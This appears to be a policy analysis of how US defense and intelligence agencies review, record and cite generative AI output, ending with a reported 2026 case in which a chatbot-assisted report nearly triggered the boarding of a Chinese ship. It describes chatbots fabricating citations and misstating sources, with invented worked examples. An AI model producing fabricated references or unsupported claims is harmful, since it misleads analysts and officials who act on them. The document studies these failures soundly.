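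The memo has this gap because it is meant to let the Army find and release its AI records, and a record of fact-checking would be a different kind of document. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Garciga said that when the Army uses an AI tool, it must still follow records law and the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government documents.

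The Army memo sets no retention period. Owners must look up each type of material in a retention schedule, a list approved by the National Archives that fixes when an agency may destroy its records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued a year after the memo, defines records more narrowly. Neither using AI nor leaving a log in the AI system creates a record by itself. Material is more likely to be a record if staff rely on it for a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system. Each agency decides what counts as a record, so the Army can keep more than the Archives would expect.

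Material used only to produce a later document is an "intermediary" record, which an agency may destroy early. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) excludes from this category early versions with comments that show how officials reached a decision, if the final version does not capture them. The Department of the Army's *Army Records Management Program* (2022), by contrast, favors keeping material. It says staff should treat information as a record when in doubt, and it counts records with no approved schedule as permanent for the time being.

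| Material from the spare-parts memorandum | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Signed memorandum | Keep for the period set for that type of document |
| Prompt and output used only to write it | May destroy once the final version exists and the office no longer needs them |
| Output that the major never used | Probably not a record under the Archives' guidance |
| Circulated draft with comments that explain the decision | Keep; not eligible for early destruction |
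| Any record that no schedule covers | Keep as permanent until the Archives approves a schedule |
| Any record of a wartime or contingency operation | Keep permanently |

The same chat could therefore disappear soon after the general signs or stay in the archives forever, depending on how the owner classifies it.

### Could an investigator reconstruct the review?

Suppose someone discovers a false citation a year after the general signed the memorandum. If the chat log survives, an investigator can compare the model's output with the memorandum and see whether the citation came from the model. Comments on the circulated draft may also survive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), a working draft is a record if it was circulated to other staff for official purposes and contains unique information, such as substantive comments that help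 explain a decision. A lawyer's note that the cited regulation covers a different kind of stock would probably qualify.

The investigator would learn much less about the checking. The major searched for the article in a library database, outside the AI system, and a supervisor who read the draft and had no comments left only initials. The file may not show which version the supervisor had open. The records kept under the memo would look the same whether the major searched and mistook a similar title for the article or never searched at all. The investigator can often establish what changed between the model's output and the final text, but can seldom establish what a reviewer saw and almost never what they checked.

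The log may also have been deleted. The early-destruction rule does not cover material that provides evidence of decision-making, but this protects a log only if someone recognizes it as evidence before it is deleted. The National Archives treats a log as a record once an agency captures it for an investigation, but the owner may already have deleted it by then.

It is also unclear whether the Army memo covers chats on GenAI.mil, which opened more than three months later. The Department of Defense runs the portal, while the memo is addressed to Army organizations. Even inside the Army, coverage was uneven in 2025. Garciga told Breaking Defense that suppliers such as Palantir and Salesforce were each adding AI features in their own way, and said, "I'm sure we're going to miss some things".

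### Checking in proportion to risk at the Energy Department

The Department of Energy oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and has its own intelligence office. Its policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (DOE P 203.1, 2025) makes users responsible for the accuracy and completeness of any output they rely on. Users "must" validate the output in a way "commensurate with the risks and intended use". This includes verifying facts, confirming that the output fits its context, and checking for fabrications, especially in content that could influence decisions.

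This sensibly keeps a strict rule from burdening trivial work. An engineer who summarizes a long email thread for personal use can skim the result, while one who drafts a safety notice should check every figure. But the policy has no risk levels or worked examples, so the user has to judge how much checking is enough. The intended use can also change. If a colleague later copies the engineer's summary into a briefing for Congress, the colleague may not know that it was checked only as a private note.

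The policy requires the department's chief AI officer to approve any "high-impact" use, as defined by the White House budget office, before it begins. That approval covers the tool and its purpose, not each document the tool produces. The policy favors openness about AI in general, but its one specific example of a mandatory label is for direct output with a legal or binding effect.

The closest thing to a rule on recording checks is a requirement that users document all data sources and transformations. A careful user might comply by listing the sources behind a report. But the requirement appears under rules on the origin of data, with an emphasis on synthetic and expanded datasets, and it does not mention a reviewer's checks.

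The policy does not cover generative AI used for basic or applied research, or as a component of a national security system. The original version did cover research to develop particular AI applications for government or national use, such as those of the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. The current text from the Department of Energy shows that a January 2026 revision, labeled an administrative change, removed that exception. The department's intelligence office writes much of its work on classified national security systems, so the policy probably does not cover most of its reports, which have separate standards for sourcing and AI labels.

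The Department of Energy tells staff to destroy electronic intermediary records at 180 days, in its notes in *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), which it updated in August 2026. If a chat from early January counts as one of these records, it is due for deletion in early July. If an error surfaced in the autumn, it would be too late to compare the final document with what the model wrote.

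### What a notice or a signature proves

| Text | Named approver | Disclosure to readers | Evidence of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, public affairs | Yes, chosen in each component's plan | Yes, if AI created central content or any part of an image; also for bylined work | A statement that review took place, without the facts or sources checked |
| Department of the Army, records | No | Only through public records requests | Prompts and output, but not the reviewer's checks |
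| Department of Energy | For high-impact uses, not for each document | Yes, for direct output with legal or binding effect | Data sources, but not the reviewer's checks |

The public affairs instruction comes closest to requiring all three, but its sample notice shows that a disclosure can prove little. According to the notice, staff "reviewed and edited" the AI-generated parts "to verify appropriateness and compliance with DoD policies and guidance". A release with an invented quotation could truthfully carry this notice if a reviewer had read the release, changed a few words and judged it suitable, but readers could easily take the notice to mean that the facts are correct. An office might also keep the notice in its template, so that it appears on every draft before anyone has read the draft.

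Similarly, a signature shows who approved the product and with what authority, but not whether anyone compared the text with a source.

Evidence of checking would look more like a laboratory notebook entry. For the spare-parts memorandum, one line might read "Paragraph 3, fall in delays: audit report, page 22, opened March 4, figure confirmed", followed by the checker's name. A second person could repeat that check in a few minutes. A dishonest or hurried reviewer could still invent the line, but anyone who opened page 22 would find out.

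### The cost in time and paperwork

A public affairs office does most of the paperwork once, when it writes its oversight plan and arranges the tests. For each release, it then checks the text and writes a notice. The notice takes a minute or two and gives readers a reason to be careful, but it may also make them trust the release less. The instruction warns that AI images can reduce trust even when they are properly labeled.

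The Army's approach adds almost no work for the drafter, because the software can save the exchange automatically. System owners, however, have to store and sort the material, and search it when somebody requests documents. Sorting by hand would be unworkable at the scale of GenAI.mil, which had more than 2 million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The saved exchanges give the Army a good chance of tracing where a fabrication came from, but little help in stopping it before publication.

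A source list would take the reviewer more time, though not much beyond the checking itself. For a sixty-citation report that takes ten hours to verify, writing one line per source at a minute each adds one hour. The list would add substantial work mainly for staff who don't already check their sources. It would let a supervisor test three or four entries instead of repeating the whole check, and give an investigator a record to examine later.

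It is unknown whether staff would still save time overall. Garciga told Breaking Defense that language models had saved Army personnel hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on complex paperwork, but the interview includes no figure for the time they spent checking the results. A source list is probably not worth the trouble for a one-page note that stays in the office, but an extra hour on top of ten is reasonable for a report that cites sources and goes to people outside the office. Public affairs offices would not need a new form, since they already have to describe their review in each product's metadata and could put the list there.

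## Intelligence standards for analysis, sources and AI citations

Intelligence analysts have had to attach a source list to many of their reports since at least 2007, though this would be new for most defense offices. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 defines good analysis, and ICD 206 defines a proper source reference. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which ODNI issued in December 2024, covers references to AI tools.

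These rules require far more of an analyst than "distrust and verify" requires of an Army major, and an analyst who follows them carefully will discover that a cited article was invented. Their weakness is that ICD 206 only requires a reference to make the source findable and does not require anyone to show that they found it.

### Nine standards for a finished report

ICD 203 grew out of a failure in 2002, when a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment by the agencies, was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons programs. Congress responded with a 2004 law that required ODNI to make a person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*).

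ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of the directive, has five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft standards" for building and presenting an argument.

| Tradecraft standard | What a report should do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Identify the sources and methods behind its judgments, and describe their quality and credibility |
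| Uncertainty | State how likely an event is and how confident the analyst is, and explain why |
| Information and judgment | Separate what the sources report from what the analyst assumes or concludes |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Address what the findings mean for the officials who will read it |
| Argument | Open with the main message, and support judgments with relevant information and coherent reasoning |
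| Change | Explain how major judgments differ from earlier ones or agree with them |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, including difficult ones |
| Visuals | Use maps, charts or images where they make the message clearer |

Citing an invented article violates the standard on sources, because nobody can properly describe the credibility of something that does not exist. It also presents a model's guess as reporting, which violates the standard on distinguishing information from judgment. But a reader who has only the finished page can't see either violation.

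Most of the nine standards concern qualities visible in the text, which language models reproduce well. For example, ICD 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. A report also may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. A chatbot can follow both rules while describing an article that it made up.

The standards were a response to cognitive bias, a problem that predates generative AI. According to The Cipher Brief, Sherman Kent, Richards Heuer and other founders of modern tradecraft started from the fact that analysts are as prone to bias as anyone else. Remedies such as weighing alternatives and stating assumptions are meant to keep analysts from misreading real evidence, and they do little when part of the evidence is fictional.

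An Air Force intelligence unit has proposed research on how to verify that a language model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources (Air University, *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*). The unit considers models that retrieve documents and answer from them "exceptionally good" at quick overviews, and thinks they may become essential to analysts.

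### How agencies grade reports after release

Every agency must evaluate its own reports against the ICD 203 standards and send ODNI a status report each year. ODNI also picks regions or subjects each year, reviews reports on them from across the agencies, and gives its findings to Congress and the agencies concerned. The best reports become training material.

If ODNI picked foreign ports as a topic, its evaluators might collect reports from several agencies and score each one. An evaluator who opened the references could find an invented article, and several invented articles from the same office would point to a problem with a tool or a habit. But the directive does not specify how many reports evaluators must read, how soon they must read them, or whether they must open any cited source. Officials may act on a report months before anyone grades it.

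Analysts who believe a report breaks the standards can complain to a designated office in their own agency. If that fails, or if they fear exposure, they can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, a senior official who works independently and can start an inquiry. This process helps an analyst whose supervisor has bent a judgment to please a policymaker, but it helps with a fabrication only once somebody suspects one. ODNI has a separate policy memorandum on revising and recalling intelligence products.

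ICD 203 does not name anyone who must check a report before release. Agency heads must ensure that reports apply the standards, and they decide how. ICD 206 defines a disseminated product partly as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated", but the definition does not describe the review, so a supervisor's read for style would arguably be enough.

### What a source reference must contain

ODNI's sourcing directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, applies only to certain types of analytic report. Each agency nominates types, and ODNI keeps a central list. The listed types go to readers outside the agency and contain assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information.

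In these reports, the analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source, or when a judgment, estimate, alternative view or confidence level depends on one. Each endnote has up to nine parts. Four are the source's producer, title, date and, if there is one, page number. Three are security markings for the endnote, the information taken from the source and the source as a whole. The endnote must also include at least one identifier, such as a report number, that lets a reader retrieve the right source. The last part is a source descriptor, which the analyst can put in the main text instead.

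A source descriptor is the part of an endnote that helps the reader judge how far to trust the source. The rest only identifies where the information came from. The descriptor might cover the source's access, expertise, motives or possible bias, the age of the information, or the chance that an adversary planted it. For a human source it could read: "A port official with direct access to the plans, who has reported reliably for three years but hopes to emigrate."

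Analysts must take the descriptor for an intelligence or diplomatic source from the source document and explain any substantial change, but they may write their own descriptors for public sources. This gives classified reporting some extra protection from fabrication, because an analyst needs the document to copy its descriptor. Public sources lack that protection, because a chatbot can invent both a newspaper and a description of it, such as "a respected local daily."

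ODNI also strongly encourages a statement that summarizes the sources as a group, covers the most important ones, and notes where they agree or conflict. A fabricated article could do particular harm here by appearing to corroborate a weak but real source.

Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. If a chatbot summarizes a newspaper article, the endnote should therefore cite the article.

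Some sources change, disappear or sit outside an agency's regular storage. If an analyst cites such a source, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year, or longer for estimates meant to stay valid beyond that. The directive's examples include a chat session transcript. In 2015 that presumably meant a conversation between people, but the wording fits a chatbot session just as well.

The directive has several exceptions:

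- An agency may ask ODNI to exempt a type of report if mission-critical circumstances will consistently prevent compliance.
- In a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, an agency may send out a report without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days.
- Copies at a lower classification may have fewer source details or none.
- Agencies remove the sourcing from any version they release to the public.

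### How analysts must cite an AI tool

Standard 206-01 took effect on December 2, 2024, and applies ICD 206 to material from outside the classified collection system. It covers publicly available information, such as news articles; commercially available information, such as satellite images that a company sells; and open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from the other two to answer an intelligence question. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Pangea Research's guide to the new standard notes that the old version did not mention AI.

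Under the standard, an analyst who relies on an AI tool must cite it in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. Pangea Research explains that the same model can give different results with a different version, prompt or set of system instructions, so a reader needs to know these. A checklist by Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, is more specific. It includes:

- the name of the tool or system
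- the model version and relevant settings
- the origin of the training data
- performance measures, such as precision and recall

Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the system detects. Both measures suit software that looks for aircraft in satellite images, because people can count the aircraft, but they are less suited to a paragraph from a chatbot. An analyst may also be unable to describe a commercial model's training data if the model's maker keeps it secret.

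For generative AI, the prompt is probably the most useful item in the source descriptor. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces an example from the standard whose source descriptor names a chatbot platform and gives the full prompt. The prompt asks for a formal report on Beijing and ends with "Include citations from National Geographic." Such a request can lead a model to invent references. The example includes no note on whether anyone looked up the citations, so an analyst could follow its form exactly and still pass on an invented magazine article.

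The amount of sourcing depends on the product. Pangea Research describes three levels:

| Product | Sourcing |
|---|---|
| Open-source assessment with analytic judgments | Full citations with descriptors of source quality |
| Curated open-source report, such as a daily media summary | Identification of each source, with less detail on quality |
| Internal research files and databases | Good metadata, but no formal citations |

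According to MeriTalk, the standard also covers reports that combine open sources with other intelligence. It probably applies only to products sent outside the agency. Mason describes a wider scope, with citations in every intelligence product that any agency creates, but Mason's list of products, from assessments to databases and graphics, closely matches ICD 206's definition of a disseminated product, which is limited to work sent outside the agency. The exceptions in ICD 206 presumably apply too, since the standard implements that directive.

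The standard also covers information obtained through intermediaries. If a data company resells social media posts, the citation should include who created the posts, where the data is stored and what the company changed. Analysts should link to the most permanent copy available, and agencies should limit sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

ODNI officials presented the standard as a supplement to human work. ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, "You just can't outsource this out to a machine". He wanted analysts to be able to cite an AI system's judgments and how it reached them. This is realistic for a classifier with a known error rate. A chatbot's version and prompt show what someone asked, but not why the model produced a particular sentence.

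### A chatbot adds a fourth article

Suppose an analyst is writing an unclassified assessment of a harbor that a foreign government is enlarging. The analyst gives a chatbot three news articles and asks for a summary with a reference for each claim. The chatbot returns four claims, each with a reference. The fourth claim is that a new pier will have fuel lines for warships, and its reference is to an article that a real naval journal never published.

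The fourth claim is also the most important. With only the first three, the harbor looks commercial.

These are compliant references for the claims, with invented publications and "(U)" as the marking for unclassified material:

| Claim | Reference | Source descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| The port authority is dredging the eastern basin | (U) *Harbor Gazette*, archive no. 2211, "Dredging Starts in Eastern Basin", May 3, 2026, p. 4; information (U), source (U) | Local daily with a reporter at the site; depends on advertising from the port |
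| The port has ordered two container cranes | (U) *Lifting Gear Monthly*, vol. 12, no. 5, archive no. 607, "Harbor Orders Two Cranes", May 2026, p. 17; information (U), source (U) | Trade magazine; relies on the manufacturer's announcement |
| The government hopes to finish in March 2027 | (U) Coastal News Agency, story no. 88104, "Minister Sets Target for Harbor", May 9, 2026; information (U), source (U) | National news agency; quotes a minister with a reason to be optimistic |
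| The new pier will have fuel lines for warships | None possible | None possible |

If the analyst uses the chatbot's summary in the assessment, the chatbot also needs a reference, which would give the platform, the model version, the date, any relevant settings and the prompt: "Summarize the three attached articles and give a reference for each claim." An accurate descriptor would also include a warning that the tool can invent references.

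An analyst should discover a fabricated citation when preparing its endnote. The chatbot may have supplied a plausible title, volume number and page, but the analyst also needs an identifier that leads to the article. If a search of the journal's archive finds nothing, the analyst removes the claim from the draft. The search takes perhaps ten minutes.

But the chatbot may also have supplied an archive number. If the analyst pastes it in without checking it, the fourth endnote looks as good as the other three. A supervisor can still catch the problem by looking up the number. The reference for the chatbot also includes the prompt, which mentions three articles, while the assessment cites four. A supervisor who noticed the mismatch would know which endnote to check first.

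The rule on keeping copies is harder to satisfy by accident. If the cited article were on a web page that might change, the agency would have to preserve a record of it, which is impossible if the chatbot invented the article. The analyst could still decide that the rule doesn't cover a journal with a permanent archive, or could save the chatbot's answer and believe that was enough.

The analyst could also cite only the chatbot for the claim about fuel lines, and the reference could be complete and truthful, because the chatbot did produce the claim in response to that prompt. ICD 206 discourages this, but its instruction to cite the most original source is worded as "should" rather than "must". A careful reader would at least see that the only evidence for a naval pier is a chatbot's answer. The disclosure warns the reader, much as a public affairs notice does, but the false claim still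 reaches them.

### Real articles that do not support the claim

Now suppose the chatbot misreports the real article about the cranes instead of inventing one. Its summary states that the port has ordered two cranes "for loading armored vehicles", but the article mentions only containers.

Every part of the endnote is still correct. The magazine exists, the archive number works, the page number is right and the descriptor is fair. A saved copy would be genuine. Link-checking software would pass the reference, and so would a supervisor who checks only that the article exists.

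The sentence still violates both ICD 206 and ICD 203. Under ICD 206, a source's relevance must be clear to a reader who consults it, or the text must explain why the source matters. ICD 203 requires relevant information behind each judgment. An article about container cranes does not support a claim about armored vehicles. But someone has to compare the sentence with page 17 to find the violation, and neither directive assigns that task to a particular person.

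Smaller distortions are harder to find. The third article reports that a minister hopes to finish the harbor by March. If the summary states that the harbor will open in March, a hurried reader who compares the two may see the same month and miss that a hope has become a fact. The standard on information and judgment exists to preserve that distinction, which could change a naval planner's schedule.

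*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes "sensemaking" as the core of an analyst's work, which includes spotting patterns, forming hypotheses and deciding between competing interpretations. If an agency has chatbots do the reading, hoping to give analysts more time for this, an analyst who has read only the summary would be interpreting the details it gives, such as armored vehicles, and could reason well about a military port that no source describes.

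Better access to sources would make the comparison quicker. ICD 206 called for a system that would give authorized readers electronic access to the cited material. With that access, checking the crane sentence against the article might take two minutes, and a supervisor could reasonably check every claim that supports a major judgment.

### Whether the sourcing standards are enough

There is a good case that intelligence agencies need no further rules. ICD 206 already requires a traceable source for every judgment that depends on one. An analyst who opens each source will find both the missing journal article and the misreported cranes, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the draft. Extra rules for AI could do harm if analysts spend their time recording model versions instead of reading the sources. On this view, the problem is compliance with existing rules, which ODNI should enforce.

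A chatbot can write a complete reference for an article that doesn't exist, so a complete reference doesn't show that someone did the work, as the argument assumes it does. The argument is still right about what a correct report looks like. Tech Policy Press cites a 2023 study in *Scientific Reports* in which 55 percent of the citations in literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fabricated, and 18 percent of those by GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, so the figures don't indicate current error rates, but they show how many well-formed references can be fabricated.

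ICD 206 calls for an endnote to include the date the analyst opened a web page only if the posting date is unknown. Zubic's checklist for the newer standard includes both a publication date and an access date, and the access date is closer to a record of checking. But an analyst can type a date without opening the page, and a chatbot can fill one in.

The standards' limited scope is a further difficulty. An informal email to a policymaker may not match any report type on ODNI's list. Internal research files need no formal citations, but a colleague may later copy a paragraph from one into a report that requires them. The intelligence directives also do not bind a military planning staff outside the intelligence community, even if its paper looks like an intelligence assessment.

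An agency may add the sources to an urgent report up to 30 days after release, but officials can act on the report much sooner. In 2026, a report from special operations nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship. Some delay in citing sources is necessary, because a warning of an attack can't wait for finished endnotes. The analyst could still open the sources before release and write up the references afterward.

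ODNI could close much of the gap by extending an existing rule. Agencies must now keep a copy of any public source they cite that might change or disappear. If they had to keep a copy of every public source they cite, an analyst could not complete the file for an invented article. This would take some storage and perhaps a minute per source. Someone would still have to read the article to find the false claim about the cranes, but a copy would be on file.

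### What the AI directive adds

ODNI also has a general directive on AI, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, signed it three days before the Biden administration ended. It applies across the intelligence community, including the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images and maps.

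Under ICD 505, personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. The harbor analyst therefore cannot blame the chatbot for what the report says about the fuel lines. But "personnel" could mean the analyst, the supervisor or the official who released the report, and the directive does not divide responsibility among them.

Staff must also be "able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings when appropriate. This gives them the authority to refuse, which is one of the conditions for effective review, but does not require them to use that authority. An analyst who could have rejected the fourth article but never looked for it has therefore not broken this clause.

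Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. The directive does not define substantial influence. Using a chatbot to write the harbor summary would surely count, but using one to correct its spelling probably would not.

Other clauses require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, audit its AI systems, and set up a process for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate output and for responding to it. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. They must also keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. A chatbot built to this requirement could show the passage behind each claim, and the fuel lines would stand out because they would have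 none.

The directive has exceptions that matter for everyday use:

- **Free public chatbots.** Most of ICD 505 does not apply to an unmodified tool that anyone can use without charge on the same terms, as long as staff use it lawfully and within policy. The risk management rules still apply.
- **Products on trial.** An agency may test a tool before buying it without following the directive, if it does not use the tool in its operations.
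- **Department tools for other work.** The directive does not cover AI that a parent department provides if staff do not use it for intelligence purposes and it does not run on intelligence networks.

The last exception affects the DIA and the NGA, which belong to the Department of Defense. The directive does not cover an NGA employee who uses GenAI.mil to draft a parking policy, but it does apply if the same employee uses it to summarize articles for the harbor assessment, because that is an intelligence purpose. Whether the sourcing rules apply depends on the report, so they apply even if the analyst used a free public chatbot.

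ICD 505 also requires agencies to follow the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which commit agencies to tempering "technological guidance" with human judgment, especially where constitutional rights or civil liberties are at stake. This commitment is too general to help as a rule for checking footnotes.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) deals directly with prompts and output, but its purpose is to protect Americans' privacy. If a prompt returns information that an agency did not already hold, and an analyst copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume that it has collected intelligence, whether or not the information is true. The privacy rules could therefore apply to an invented detail about a real American without prompting anyone to check it. In early 2025, a public database of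 AI policies listed the guidance as a proposal, not a final rule.

### Current status and the Senate bill

The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list with entries up to March 2025, marks several directives as withdrawn or rescinded, but not ICD 203, ICD 206, Standard 206-01 or ICD 505. ODNI (2025) added Standard 206-01 to its public database in March 2025. The Trump administration amended ICD 505 to reflect its orders ending diversity programs but left the clauses on staff responsibility in place.

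ICD 505 still needs revision because it takes its minimum risk practices from a companion framework and from National Security Memorandum 25, which the June 2026 memorandum replaced. The clauses on accountability, notice and the right to reject AI findings do not depend on the old memorandum, so ODNI could keep them unchanged.

Congress could also set requirements by law. Section 603 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, includes AI oversight provisions that would bind the agencies only if enacted.

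## The 2026 intelligence report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, with military aircraft already in the air. The episode became public on September 18, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relies on four anonymous sources and omits most of what a reader would need to judge how well people checked the report.

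### What CNN's sources described

According to the report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. All four sources said that the military then planned to intercept it. In the CNN passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that planes were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

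According to the account summarized in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

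CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Greenbaum (2026), in *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'*, is certain that it was nothing usable in a nuclear bomb, but CNN did not go that far.

The accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. CNN's phrase, "a special operations command analyst", could mean either US Special Operations Command or its Pacific branch, the Hawaii-based Special Operations Command Pacific. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the analyst at the parent command but traces the intelligence about the manifest to the Pacific branch. Three senators who later wrote about the episode attributed the circulated report to the Pacific branch.

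CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It was probably not the version of GenAI.mil that most staff use, because that portal is cleared only for unclassified data and the chatbot drew on secret intelligence. Pasting secret material into an unclassified tool would also have been a security breach, and none of the accounts mentions one. A classified system would not necessarily have been more reliable, since a former senior official told CNN, according to Ynet, that the government's internal tools are not always fundamentally different from commercial ones.

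### Checking the chatbot's answer

The Pentagon's 2023 interim guidance advised all personnel to verify and cross-check what a model produces. An Army or Marine analyst would also have been instructed to "distrust and verify", but the accounts do not give the analyst's service. Either way, the analyst was responsible for the first check, and the obvious method was to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest.

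How much that would have helped depends on the kind of error. If the chatbot invented an item, anyone who read the manifest would have noticed within minutes that it was missing. But if the manifest listed something with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as vacuum pumps, which many factories and uranium enrichment plants need, the analyst might still have needed a nuclear specialist to judge what it was for. The chatbot could also have confused two ships with similar names, in which case the cargo and manifest would be real but belong to another vessel. CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", fits any of these errors.

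None of the accounts describes a check by the analyst. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) states that the analyst did not detect the error, but this could mean that the analyst checked badly or did not check at all.

The mix of sources may have made the chatbot's answer more convincing. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that analysts must keep checking information against multiple sources (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). That is sound advice, but the chatbot had already drawn on two kinds of source, and a hurried reader could have mistaken their combined use for corroboration. The analyst had to read the intercepted message and the public record separately to find out whether each independently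 indicated nuclear components, which corroboration would have required.

### Turning the answer into a report

Under the intelligence community's rules, a reader would expect a report at this stage to cite the underlying intelligence and the AI tool, and to disclose that AI had helped. Those rules may not have applied, because they cover intelligence agencies and particular types of report, and the accounts do not identify the type. An urgent wartime report could also have gone out before its sourcing was complete.

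CNN reported that officials found out about the AI only when they "dug deeper into the report", which suggests that the first page carried no prominent notice of AI use. But the analyst may have disclosed it in a little-read endnote, or somebody may have dropped the notice when copying the report into another message. Agencies may also leave the notice out to protect an operation.

The standard format made the report more persuasive. Ynet describes the report as the kind of document that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable. Officers would probably have asked where the claim came from if they had seen it in a screenshot of a chatbot conversation, but the usual headings gave them less reason to ask.

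An AI model asked only to format a report can still change its meaning by removing a caveat. If the chatbot's first answer said that the cargo "could include" parts suitable for a nuclear program, and the finished report said that the ship was carrying them, the formatting step would have turned a possibility into a stated fact. CNN published neither text, so this remains a guess. An investigator could settle it by comparing the first answer with the finished report.

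### Releasing the report

ICD 203 leaves review before release to each agency, and none of the accounts describes the procedure at the analyst's command.

It is unclear whether anyone approved this report. The Maritime Executive writes that the analyst sent it "up the chain of command", which might suggest that superiors read it before it circulated. Schuler and Feng write only that it circulated, and Ynet says the analyst circulated it. The analyst may have been allowed to send some reports without approval, or a supervisor may have read this one and, because it was polished, found nothing wrong with its form or reasoning. Any legal consequences for the analyst or superiors would depend partly on which of these happened.

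### Acting on the report

The people who received the report may have had little contact with its writer. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. The Pacific branch is based in Hawaii. If the report came from there, officers on the other side of the world would have had to judge it mostly from its text.

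The general guidance on generative AI does not specifically require those officers to check a report that someone else produced with a chatbot. Even so, one would expect a commander to seek independent confirmation before sending armed personnel onto a Chinese ship. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). He was discussing targeting more broadly, but a boarding based on a single report raises the same problem.

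Officials examined the report and stopped the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with the discovery, but the CNN text that Slashdot reproduces credits officials. None of the accounts identifies these officials or explains why they looked again. It is also unclear whether they consulted the manifest, went back to the intercepted messages, asked the analyst, or did all three.

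### Did review work, or did luck intervene?

Review arguably worked, because nobody boarded the ship. Military operations pass through several stages so that people at one stage can catch mistakes made at another, and it makes sense to put the last check just before the use of force. The officials had enough time, knowledge and access to find the error, and the authority to act on it. The Maritime Executive calls the episode "merely a misuse of resources" because someone caught the mistake in time.

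The opposite reading is that the earlier stages failed and luck prevented a boarding. A false claim passed from a chatbot to an analyst, into a formal report, across the military and into an operational plan, and any review along the way failed to stop it. If the officials had been busier that day, or had trusted the report's format a little more, the boarding might have gone ahead.

More evidence could distinguish between these readings:

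| Question | Review worked if | Luck intervened if |
|---|---|---|
| Why did officials look again? | A standing rule required them to recheck the intelligence before a boarding | Someone happened to have a doubt or hear a remark |
| Could the boarding have begun without the check? | No, the forces had to wait for the result | Yes, it would have gone ahead on schedule |
| What had earlier reviewers done? | They had marked the cargo claim as unconfirmed | They had accepted it without seeing the manifest, or nobody had reviewed it |
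| What happened to other false reports? | The same check had caught them | Some had led to operations, or people had caught them by chance |

The first two questions matter most, and the orders for the operation might answer both. If the orders required officials to confirm the cargo before anyone boarded, it would be less alarming that planes were already in the air, since aircraft may take off early to be in position while commanders are still deciding. If there was no such requirement, the flights show how close the military came to boarding the ship.

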